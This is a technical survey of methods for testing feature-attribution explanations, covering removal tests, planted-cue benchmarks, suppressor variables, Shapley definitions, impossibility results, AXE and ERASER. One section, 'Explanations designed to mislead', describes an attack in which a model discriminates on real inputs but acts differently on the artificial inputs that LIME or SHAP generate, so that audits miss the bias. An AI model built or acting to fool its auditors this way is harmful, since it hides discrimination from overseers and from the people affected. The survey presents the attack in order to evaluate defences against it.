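In one study, researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds, using five kinds of cue (a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue). The labels were otherwise random, so the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy had to rely on the cue. Nearly all the credit in their maps should therefore fall inside the altered region, but none of the five attribution methods consistently put it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit inside regions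 that covered 40% of the image, compared with about 40% for a map of random scores. The methods were also better at detecting a watermark that was present than one that was missing.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and a model trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate. Some researchers read attention weights as relevance scores, but in this model the articles received only 8.6% of the total attention weight. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so the only informative words received barely more weight than the average word.

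Expecting all the credit to fall on the cue may be too strict. A network may detect a change in brightness by comparing the altered region with its surroundings, and so use both. Suppressor variables, which are features that help only by correcting for something else, can also deserve credit even though they don't predict the label on their own. This objection is much weaker for the articles in the beer reviews, because the model can tell "a" from "the" without context.

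Zhou and colleagues did not run removal tests on these maps, but their design includes a case where such a test should fail. Covering the watermark on a positive image should change the network's answer, so a correct map would score well. A negative image has no watermark, and removing parts of the image won't add one. The answer should therefore stay the same whatever the tester removes, and a correct map should score no better than a random one.

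FunnyBirds, which Hesse and others introduced in 2023, is a collection of computer-generated birds made of parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Software can draw the same bird without one of these parts. The fall in the class score shows how much the network relied on the missing part, and the tester compares this with the map. Redrawing the bird avoids the black patches that disrupt a network's predictions, but the reference answer still comes from removal. FunnyBirds can therefore test whether a map predicts the effect of a clean removal, but not whether removal is the right way to define relevance.

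### Patches that the model ignores

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues plant a feature that should get no credit. They start with an image of random noise and an ordinary trained network. A program adjusts one patch of the image until the patch activates a chosen class. It then adjusts a second patch to activate another class without affecting the first class's score, whether or not the first patch is present. A correct map for the first class should give the second patch no credit.

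They made 1,000 such images and checked the planted answers by removing the patches. The outputs that should have stayed the same changed by about 7% on average, so the second patch was only nearly irrelevant. The table shows some of their results. The first score measures how much credit the ignored patch received, and 0 is ideal.

| Method | Credit to the ignored patch (lower is better) | Sharing credit between two sufficient patches (higher is better) |
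|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Gradients | 0.835 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.221 |

The last column comes from images with two patches that are each enough to predict the same class, like the head and tail of the dog. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, tended to find only one patch. Guided Backpropagation did best on this test, but in the other test it had also highlighted the patch that the network ignored. Both tests were needed because, as Khakzar and colleagues point out, a method can appear to divide credit fairly between the patches just by highlighting everything.

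The experiment did not compare removal tests. Its definition of an ignored patch also depends on removal, which may favour methods that work by removing parts of the image. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and a network can be sensitive to tiny changes in a patch even if replacing the whole patch with noise has no effect. The poor score for gradients therefore shows that they do not reliably identify patches that are ignored in this sense, but they may still measure sensitivity to tiny changes correctly.

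### Removal tests against known Shapley values

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran removal tests alongside a known answer. They generated tables of numbers from a probability distribution they had chosen, so when they removed a feature, they could calculate exactly which values it might have taken given the other features. From this they could calculate the true Shapley values for each prediction, which is rarely possible with real datasets.

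They measured how closely each attribution method's scores correlated with the true Shapley values, then evaluated the same methods with four tests. One correlates each feature's score with the effect of removing only that feature. Another, monotonicity, adds features in the map's order and checks whether the size of their effects follows that order. The other two are ROAR and infidelity.

The next table shows how closely each test's ranking of the methods matched the ranking based on Shapley values. The figures are rank correlations calculated from the average scores that Liu and colleagues published. The artificial data had moderately correlated features. The other two datasets imitate real measurements of wine and forest fires.

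| Test | Artificial data | Simulated wine | Simulated forest fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Monotonicity | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Infidelity | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Removing one feature at a time was the most dependable test, while ROAR and monotonicity were erratic. On the artificial data, ROAR ranked the methods almost perfectly. On the wine data, it gave its lowest score, 0.549, to the method whose maps were closest to the Shapley values, while random maps scored 0.698. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can mislead when features are strongly correlated. This may explain the wine result, but they did not test whether it does.

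Monotonicity failed on the artificial data partly because it gave its highest score to breakDown, the method furthest from the Shapley values. Liu and colleagues explain that breakDown chooses features greedily by their effect on the output, an approach that suits this test particularly well.

These correlations are rough, because each involves only six or seven methods, and some differ only slightly. The Shapley values are also only one possible set of correct answers. This version preserves the links between features, so it can assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use, as it did for body mass index in Chen and colleagues' example. A test whose results don't match these values may be correctly measuring something else. Even so, ROAR's change from 0.99 to 0.11 shows that passing a check on one artificial dataset does not guarantee passing it on another.

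### How often do images agree?

Testers can still measure reliability when there is no planted answer. Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods and an edge filter on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one network that classified the photographs with 86% accuracy. The table shows alpha for three scores and two replacement values, with and without the edge filter in the comparison. The first two rows are for removing 100 of the 1,024 pixels.

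| Score | Mean colour, with edge filter | Random colours, with edge filter | Mean colour, without edge filter | Random colours, without edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Removing one pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest of these was only 0.48. Even that value depended on the edge filter, which consistently ranked low when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Without the filter, the value fell to 0.37, so there was less agreement about the methods that people might actually use.

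Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores don't reliably predict which method will be most faithful on future images. This is true for individual images, but their averages over 10,000 images were precise enough to show reliably which method scored higher overall. A higher average is evidence that a method is more faithful only if the test is valid, meaning that it measures faithfulness.

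The two removal orders produced opposite results. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. An edge filter uses no information about the network, so its good score is clear evidence that this version of the test did not measure faithfulness.

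Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, an edge filter gives its lowest scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP produce negative scores, so the pixels removed first as "least relevant" were those with the most negative scores. In theory, removing them should raise the class score, but the network was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the score on those images had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat a random ranking.

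A map's score can also depend more on the image than on the map. For SHAP, the areas for the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A large area is good in one order and bad in the other, so a positive correlation suggests that some images lose their class easily whatever the tester removes. Comparing each map with a random ranking on the same image would partly correct for the image's effect.

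Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network, and they conclude that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to eight datasets and more scores, and also found that different scores seem to measure different things. They had some success reducing noise in sensitivity-n by removing whole segments of an image instead of random pixels. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing the model's training to make rankings more consistent, although the rankings then describe a different model. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call testing such scores meta-evaluation and offer a tool, MetaQuantus, for identifying the reliable ones.

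### High agreement without a removal test

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found much higher agreement with a test that removes nothing. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class and two from other classes, and measured how much of a map's credit fell on the target-class photographs. On mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the network and the score.

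This doesn't show that mosaics are a better test than removal, because alpha depends on which methods are compared, as the edge filter showed, and Fresz and colleagues compared a different set. Agreement also depended on the task. For one of their scores on ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 when the mosaics combined cats with sports cars, and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole.

The mosaic test also assumes that the network finds its evidence for a class in the photographs of that class. This is plausible for cats and cars, but less so for two similar breeds of mountain dog. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that a map could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph. A method that produced such a map for every image would get perfect and therefore consistent scores, even though its maps explained almost nothing.

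### When the score becomes the target

Researchers can also learn what a test rewards by searching for the map that gets the best possible score. Wang and Wang (2024) do this for deletion in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*. They point out that studies of removal tests usually compare familiar attribution methods, even though the tests exist because nobody knows how good those methods are. The conclusions can also depend on which methods a study includes. In their example, changing the replacement value greatly affected the scores of gradient maps but had much less effect on those of Grad-CAM.

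A deletion score depends only on the order of removal, so Wang and Wang search the possible orders directly. An image divided into 49 patches has about 6 × 10⁶² of them, and they prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They approximate it first with a greedy search, which at each step removes the patch that lowers the class score most. A slower search, simulated annealing, repeatedly swaps two patches in the order. It keeps every swap that helps and some that don't, so it can escape orders that no single swap can improve. Even the greedy search scored much better than all the existing attribution methods they tested.

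Wang and Wang regard the best order as the exact importance of each patch under deletion. This is true by definition, but the order may not describe how the network classified the original image. Suppose a network ignores the sky in a photograph, but a black square in the sky makes the image look like a crossword puzzle. The search will put the sky first because covering it harms the classification most. Wang and Wang use their searches to study this problem and report that removing larger patches greatly reduces it but makes the explanation coarser.

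Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network that uses the classifier's internal layers to score every pixel. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest. The second network is rewarded if the classifier still predicts the original class. Because k varies over the whole range, the training objective approximates the area under the insertion curve. Some randomness in the choice of pixels allows the network to be trained with gradients.

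Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others, using four classifiers. The score was the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds per map, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE.

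The results on held-out photographs show that Ra-NEM did not simply memorise good maps for its training images. They can't show whether the maps are faithful, because the training and the test used the same definition of success. Ra-NEM also trained with black, blurred and noisy replacement pixels, and the main test used black and blurred ones. When Møller and colleagues tried each of the three replacements on one classifier, Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients every time, but it had trained with all three.

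Møller and colleagues also randomized the classifier's weights, which changed the maps almost completely. They take this as a sign that Ra-NEM depends on how the classifier works and has not just learned to outline objects. But the result doesn't show this, because Ra-NEM reads the classifier's internal layers, and scrambling them would change its maps even if it had learned to use those layers to outline objects. Testing Ra-NEM on a classifier that relies on a planted watermark would be more informative, because a map that outlined the object would then be wrong.

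Optimizing a score is reasonable if it measures what the user cares about, such as how few pixels are needed to preserve a prediction. But a good score is then no longer independent evidence that the map is faithful. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows a milder form of this problem, in which a test can favour a method because both handle missing features the same way. On handwritten digits, methods based on Shapley values did best both when the test replaced missing features with zeros and when it used a separately trained model, probably because both the methods and the tests consider feature sets of every size.

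### Nine scores on the same maps

Using several scores makes it harder for a method to rank first by suiting only one of them. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 attribution methods on three photograph collections and two networks. They used five scores based on changing the image, three based on agreement with human annotations, and one that measures whether the map changes when the tester asks about a different class.

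The table gives the rank correlations between deletion and five of the other scores, calculated from Kavak and Wachinger's published averages. It leaves out the methods that they ran on only one of the networks.

| Score | Rank correlation with deletion |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.79 |
| Insertion | 0.78 |
| Pointing game | 0.66 |
| Change between classes | 0.17 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.08 |

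Deletion and insertion agreed fairly well, though both used the same replacement value here, the average colour of the training images. Deletion and monotonicity correlation are both called measures of faithfulness, and both measure the effect of changing pixels, but their rankings were almost unrelated, so the two scores are evidently not interchangeable.

Agreement with annotations is not enough to show that a relevance map is correct. Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that ran on only one network, had its highest-scoring pixel inside the annotated object 91% of the time, the best result of any method. However, its faithfulness correlation was about zero, and its maps for different classes were very similar.

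One method, which averages Integrated Gradients over 16 baselines of random noise, still came first on seven of the nine scores and second on the other two. Kavak and Wachinger had proposed it as a simpler alternative to methods that use image-generating networks to choose the path from the baseline to the image. They criticise one of these, DiffIG, for training part of its system on the same combination of insertion and deletion later used to evaluate it. Turning that part off preserved 96% to 99% of the best score, so most of DiffIG's success did not depend on it.

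Their own comparison may also favour their method a little. Its noise baselines are mid-grey on average, close to the average colour that the tests use for removed pixels, while standard Integrated Gradients starts from black. Picard and colleagues showed that rankings can change with the replacement value. But this similarity can't easily explain why the method's maps also changed the most between classes, since calculating that score doesn't involve removing pixels. Leading on both kinds of score is therefore better evidence for the method than leading on deletion alone, although the nine scores could still share a flaw that only a planted answer would reveal.

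### Are planted cues too simple?

A watermark is small, has a clear boundary and may be the only thing the network uses. A network that recognises birds in ordinary photographs may combine many overlapping cues. An attribution method or a removal test that succeeds on the watermark could therefore still fail on the bird photographs.

Some evidence supports this objection. Tomsett and colleagues first tried to generate images with known answers, but this required very simple models, and the results did not show what would happen with more complex models and data. Zhou and colleagues found that success with one planted cue did not carry over even to other planted cues. As the networks became more accurate during training and so relied more on the cue, SHAP gave more credit to watermarks, but this trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and cue. SHAP was also better at finding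 conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although people most need help noticing faint cues.

Zhou and colleagues reply that real datasets contain similar artefacts and that models do use them. The copyright tag in the horse photographs was one such artefact. Failure on a planted cue is also more informative than success. If a method can't find a watermark that fully determines a network's answers, we have little reason to trust it to find a subtler cue. A removal test would be similarly hard to defend if it scored a map that outlines the bird above one that marks the watermark.

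Making the artificial data more realistic would narrow the gap. For their artificial wines, Liu and colleagues copied the correlations between 11 measurements of real wine and based the quality ratings on those of similar real wines. They accept that a gap almost certainly remains, because nobody knows the exact process that produced the real data.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers plant a cue in their own data, train a model that has to use it, and check whether their attribution method finds it. A tester could use the same model to check a removal test. They would use the test to score three maps, one marking the cue, one outlining the main object and one random, and would apply it to the real model only if the map of the cue scored best. For a hospital, planting a faint mark about the size of a small lesion would be a more relevant trial than planting a large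 watermark.

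## What theory says a removal test can establish

Suppose a removal test has picked out the correct map of a planted cue, and a relevance map of a real model then clearly beats a random ranking on held-out inputs. This result supports only the claim that replacing the map's top-ranked features with a particular value changed this model's output more than replacing the same number of randomly chosen features. The claim extends to new inputs only if they resemble those in the test. A different model or replacement value needs a new test.

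### Causes of the output and causes in the world

A removal test is an experiment on a model, so it can identify causes of the model's output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a real property of an object from the number the model receives. For example, a model might diagnose flu partly from a patient's recorded temperature. If changing the record from 39 to 37 degrees changes the diagnosis, the recorded number is a cause of the output. But fever does not cause flu, and cooling the patient would not cure it. The tester controls the numbers directly, so they do not need to know what causes what in the patient.

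The same gap appears in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, which measured how an applicant's entries affect the predicted risk of default. Experiments on the model cannot show whether an applicant who changed what those entries describe would be more likely to repay.

### A feature that only cancels noise

A model can depend on a feature that reveals nothing about the label by itself. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple case. Imagine a microphone that records a signal z, which is either +1 or −1, plus noise η from a fan. A second microphone records only the fan:

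x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

The label is z, and the model computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise exactly. The sign of the output is the prediction. The second feature, x₂, is a suppressor variable. In the table, the noise is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the tester removes x₂ by setting it to its average, 0.

| Label | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Output with x₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
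| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 (wrong) |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 | +3 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 (wrong) |

Removing x₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%, even though x₂ alone gives no information about the label, because each noise value occurs equally often with both labels. A model retrained on x₁ alone also reaches at most 67%, because the readings 1 and −1 each occur with both labels.

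*cc-Shapley* (2026) connects suppressors to collider bias, which can arise when two variables both influence a third. The signal and the noise are unrelated, but they become related once someone knows the first microphone's reading, x₁. If x₁ is 1, noise of 0 implies a signal of +1, and noise of 2 implies a signal of −1.

Raskutti and colleagues also define a marginal sense of relevance, in which a feature is relevant only if it is informative about the label by itself. The suppressor is irrelevant in the marginal and causal senses but relevant in the functional, conditional and predictive senses.

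Wilming and colleagues also study a more general model in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If c is the correlation, s₁ the standard deviation of the noise in x₁, and α the model's weight on x₁, then removing x₂ raises the mean squared error by α²c²s₁². A removal test therefore gives the suppressor x₂ some importance whenever the noise is correlated.

How much importance the suppressor gets depends on the method. In one of their examples, its weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, so a gradient map would rank it first. But according to their removal formulas, removing the informative feature raises the error by about 0.73, compared with only 0.12 for the suppressor. The suppressor has a large weight partly because its values vary little.

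### Is the test right about the suppressor?

On one reading, the test correctly shows that the model depends on the second microphone. If that microphone failed and sent only zeros, a third of the predictions would be wrong, which an engineer responsible for the system would want to know.

Wilming and colleagues instead favour the view that the test is wrong about relevance. They argue that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume it is statistically associated with the label, and they propose requiring this association before a feature counts as important. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) likewise treats credit for a suppressor as a false positive.

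Misreading a suppressor can have practical consequences. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use an attribute only to remove its influence from other features. An auditor who saw a high score for a patient's sex might suspect bias when the model was only using it to correct a blood measurement that differs between the sexes. Explanations that recommend changes can mislead in the same way. If the microphone readings are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the smallest change that reaches the model's decision boundary sets both to ½. A reader might take this as advice to increase the fan noise, which would have no effect on the signal.

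The first reading fits the usual meaning of faithfulness. The proposed requirement also has a serious problem with interactions. Suppose the label is 1 when two switches are in the same position and 0 otherwise, and each switch is on half the time. Neither switch alone predicts the label, so neither would count as important, even though together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues leave interactions to future work. They also acknowledge that real suppressors may be weakly associated with the label, and it is unclear what score would be correct then.

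Their objection does matter to anyone who uses a map to learn about the data. A removal test counts both the copyright tag in the horse photographs and the fan noise as relevant, but only the tag predicts the label by itself. A tester can distinguish these cases by also measuring how well each highlighted feature predicts the label on its own, although this check would miss the switches.

Some attribution methods give the suppressor a score of zero because they account for correlations in the data. One scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the microphone example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Such a map shows where the signal is, but not that the model needs the second microphone.

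### Independent and conditional replacement

The two versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared fill in missing features differently. If S is the set of known features, they define the model's average output as follows:

Independent: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Independent replacement draws the unknown features from the dataset without regard to the known ones. Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the known values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions coincide only when the features are independent of one another. The microphone example shows how far apart they can be. The model's output is 1 for both of these recordings:

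| Recording | Independent scores for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 | 3 and −2 | 1 and 0 |

In the first recording, x₂ already has its average value, so independent replacement makes no difference on average and x₂ gets no credit. But x₁ = 1 leaves both labels equally likely, and learning that x₂ = 0 determines the label, so the conditional version divides the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. In the second recording, x₂ lowers the output by 2 compared with average noise, so its independent score is −2. Its conditional score is zero because a reading of 3 on the first microphone occurs only when the signal is +1, so x₂ adds no information.

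Independent scores therefore describe how changing a number affects the output, while conditional scores describe what one can infer about the output from knowing the number. Removal tests differ in the same way. Setting x₂ to its mean changes the output for the second recording but not the first. A perfect infilling program would restore the 2 in the second recording, so x₂ would appear irrelevant there.

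Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is the right choice for explaining a model. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the reading of sensor A. When both read 1, independent replacement gives A a score of ½ and B a score of 0, while conditional replacement gives each ¼. They consider it an error to credit B, which the model ignores. The original SHAP paper defined its scores with conditional replacement and used independent replacement only as an approximation that was easier to compute, but Janzing and colleagues consider independent replacement the better definition.

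However, independent replacement can create impossible inputs. It may combine x₁ = 3 with x₂ = −2, which gives an output of 5 even though the signal never exceeds 1. This does little harm in a linear model, but a deep network may behave unpredictably on such inputs. Conditional replacement avoids the problem if the tester can estimate how the features depend on one another, which is difficult when there are many features.

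### What the scores cannot reveal

A map can pass a removal test and still not show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose two loan models use only income, scaled so that the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model's output equals income. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as income goes from 0 to ½, then falls steadily, reaching 1 at the applicant's income. Removing income lowers both outputs from 1 to 0, and both SHAP and Integrated Gradients give income a score of 1 in both models. But a small pay rise would increase the first model's output and reduce the second's.

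Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers attribution methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is the same as if its function were explained alone.

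The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls with income. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly in the two cases, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule:

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

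The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about, as a black image or a set of training examples usually does. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. One can then keep the behaviour near the input fixed and change the function further away until the score takes any desired value. Reasonably large neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

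This result covers the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages. One of their examples is the family f(x) = ax² − x at the point x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average zero and their squares average between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for about 30% of the models. The paper omits the zero-average condition, but the result can fail without it. For example, if the only baseline value is 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

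Their experiments used ten neural networks for each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, probably because they describe the model's behaviour close to the input. On images, where the features were single pixels, all the methods were close to random guessing.

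Other impossibility results rest on different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* concerns feature rankings that change when a model is retrained. It proposes averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models. This reduced ranking reversals to under 1%, but it gives interchangeable features tied scores. A removal test on any one of those models could show that the tie is wrong for that model.

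### Asking the model directly

The theorem applies to conclusions drawn from the scores alone. Anyone who can run the model can also test it directly, for example by entering a slightly higher income and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries will reveal whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided its output cannot change faster than a known rate. Under that limit, a change of a given size must span a minimum range of inputs, so some of the queries will eventually fall within it.

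In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the test checks whether changing them by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect such a dependence with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. By the same calculation, one pixel would take five queries and 20 pixels about 200 million.

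A removal test also consists of direct queries, so the theorem does not undermine its measurements. In the loan example, it correctly shows that replacing the applicant's income with the baseline lowers both outputs by 1. It would be a mistake to use that result to predict the effect of a small pay rise, which the tester never tried.

### The case against altering inputs

Rawal and colleagues object to using sensitivity to altered inputs as the criterion at all. They propose three principles for scoring explanations:

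- **Local contextualization:** the best explanation may differ from one input to another.
- **Model relativism:** the best explanation may differ from one model to another.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

Tests that compare a map with a fixed answer can violate the first two principles. For linear models, some benchmarks use the weights as the correct answer for every input. If such a benchmark checks only the order of the features, it also treats weights of 0.99 and 0.01 the same as weights of 0.99 and 0.98. Removal tests satisfy the first two principles but violate the third.

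Their alternative, AXE, never alters an input:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores for one input, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k examples in the dataset that are most similar on those features.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the input.
4. Repeat this for every input and report how often the guess is correct.

The tester should exclude the input itself in step 2, because it would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour.

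Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE with four clusters of points centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the point (2, 2), the model predicts 1 for all neighbours with a similar x₁ but for only half of those with a similar x₂, so AXE correctly ranks x₁ above x₂. Adding a little random noise to x₁ would not change the prediction, because the point is far from the boundary. Adding enough noise to cross the boundary would often produce points unlike any in the data.

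### Explanations designed to mislead

The strongest evidence for AXE comes from an attack that Slack and others published in 2019. The attacker builds a model that uses a protected attribute, such as race or gender, for every realistic input, but uses a harmless feature for the kind of artificial input that LIME or SHAP generates. The explanation then points to the harmless feature and hides the discrimination.

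Rawal and colleagues built ten such cases from data on credit and criminal justice. They checked whether each test gave a higher score to an explanation that ranked the protected attribute first than to one that ranked an innocuous decoy first. A test that adds noise to the top-ranked feature failed in three cases, one that adds noise to the low-ranked features failed in seven, and AXE succeeded in all ten.

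The count of three failures understates how badly the first of these tests did. In all four cases built on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, it gave higher scores to explanations that ranked some other, unrelated feature first than to the correct explanations. These tests correctly measured the model's response to the altered inputs, but the attacker had made the model behave differently on those inputs than on real people.

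The cases suited AXE because a single feature determined nearly all the predictions. The correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, but the decoys still scored between 0.68 and 0.77. Always guessing the model's more common prediction might score about as well as the decoys, so an AXE score, like a removal score, needs to be compared with the score of a random ranking.

### What AXE assumes

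AXE treats a feature as important if it helps predict the model's output on real data, whether or not the model uses it. If two sensors are identical, AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names sensor A and one that names sensor B, regardless of which sensor the model uses. In the microphone example with n = 1, AXE scores x₁ above x₂, which does no better than chance. This matches Wilming and colleagues' position on suppressors. Like their approach, AXE has difficulty with the two switches, because neither switch alone predicts the output.

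*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the principles to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform similarly. It restates model relativism to require different explanations for models that make similar predictions by different internal means. But AXE uses only the data and the model's predictions, so it cannot distinguish two models whose predictions are identical on all the data.

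AXE also ignores the direction of an effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave opposite signs to body mass index for the diabetes patient, and their AXE scores in the 2025 paper were 1.0 and 0.8. With five neighbours, that is a difference of one neighbour, and it doesn't show which method had the sign right.

Rawal and colleagues also object that someone can design an attribution method to suit a sensitivity test, but the same is true of AXE, since a method could choose, for each input, features on which the input's nearest neighbours share its prediction.

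An auditor's choice between the two approaches depends on the accusation. AXE can show that gender predicts a lender's decisions even when the model behaves deceptively on artificial inputs. But if another column in the data closely tracks gender, the auditor can find out which column the model uses only by changing one and holding the other fixed.

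## Removal tests on language models, medical scans and brain recordings

Most of the removal tests described so far covered parts of photographs. Other kinds of data make these tests harder to design. A sentence with a word missing may no longer be grammatical, a tumour may fill a tiny part of a scan, and dozens of brain recordings may come from the same person.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

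ERASER is a collection of seven language datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. To test maps on these data, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined text versions of the necessity and sufficiency tests. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class, and r the highlighted words:

Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

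High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value is better. It means that the highlighted words alone nearly preserve the prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives a 0.90 probability that the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" is positive. The table shows the scores for three maps that each highlight one word. The probabilities are invented.

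| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| thin | 0.97 | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

"Superb" does best on both scores. "Thin" has negative comprehensiveness because the model becomes more confident once the criticism is gone.

DeYoung and colleagues scored a whole ranking by testing its top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaging the results. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, but it may have had an advantage because it computes its scores by removing words, as the test does.

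Plausibility and faithfulness diverged widely on articles about clinical trials. Attention weights agreed with the human markings much better than LIME did, scoring 0.506 against 0.014 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But removing the words with the highest attention weights did not make the model less confident. Comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for a random ranking.

### Sentences with missing words

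Deleting "superb" from "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" leaves a sentence few reviewers would write. A tester can instead replace the word with a special mask token. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, learned to fill in masked words during initial training, but later training for a particular task normally uses complete texts.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that for a single trained model, replacing the word clearly caused the fall in confidence. They question what determines the size of the fall. In their example, someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which never appeared in this training, so the output depends largely on the model's random starting point and settings.

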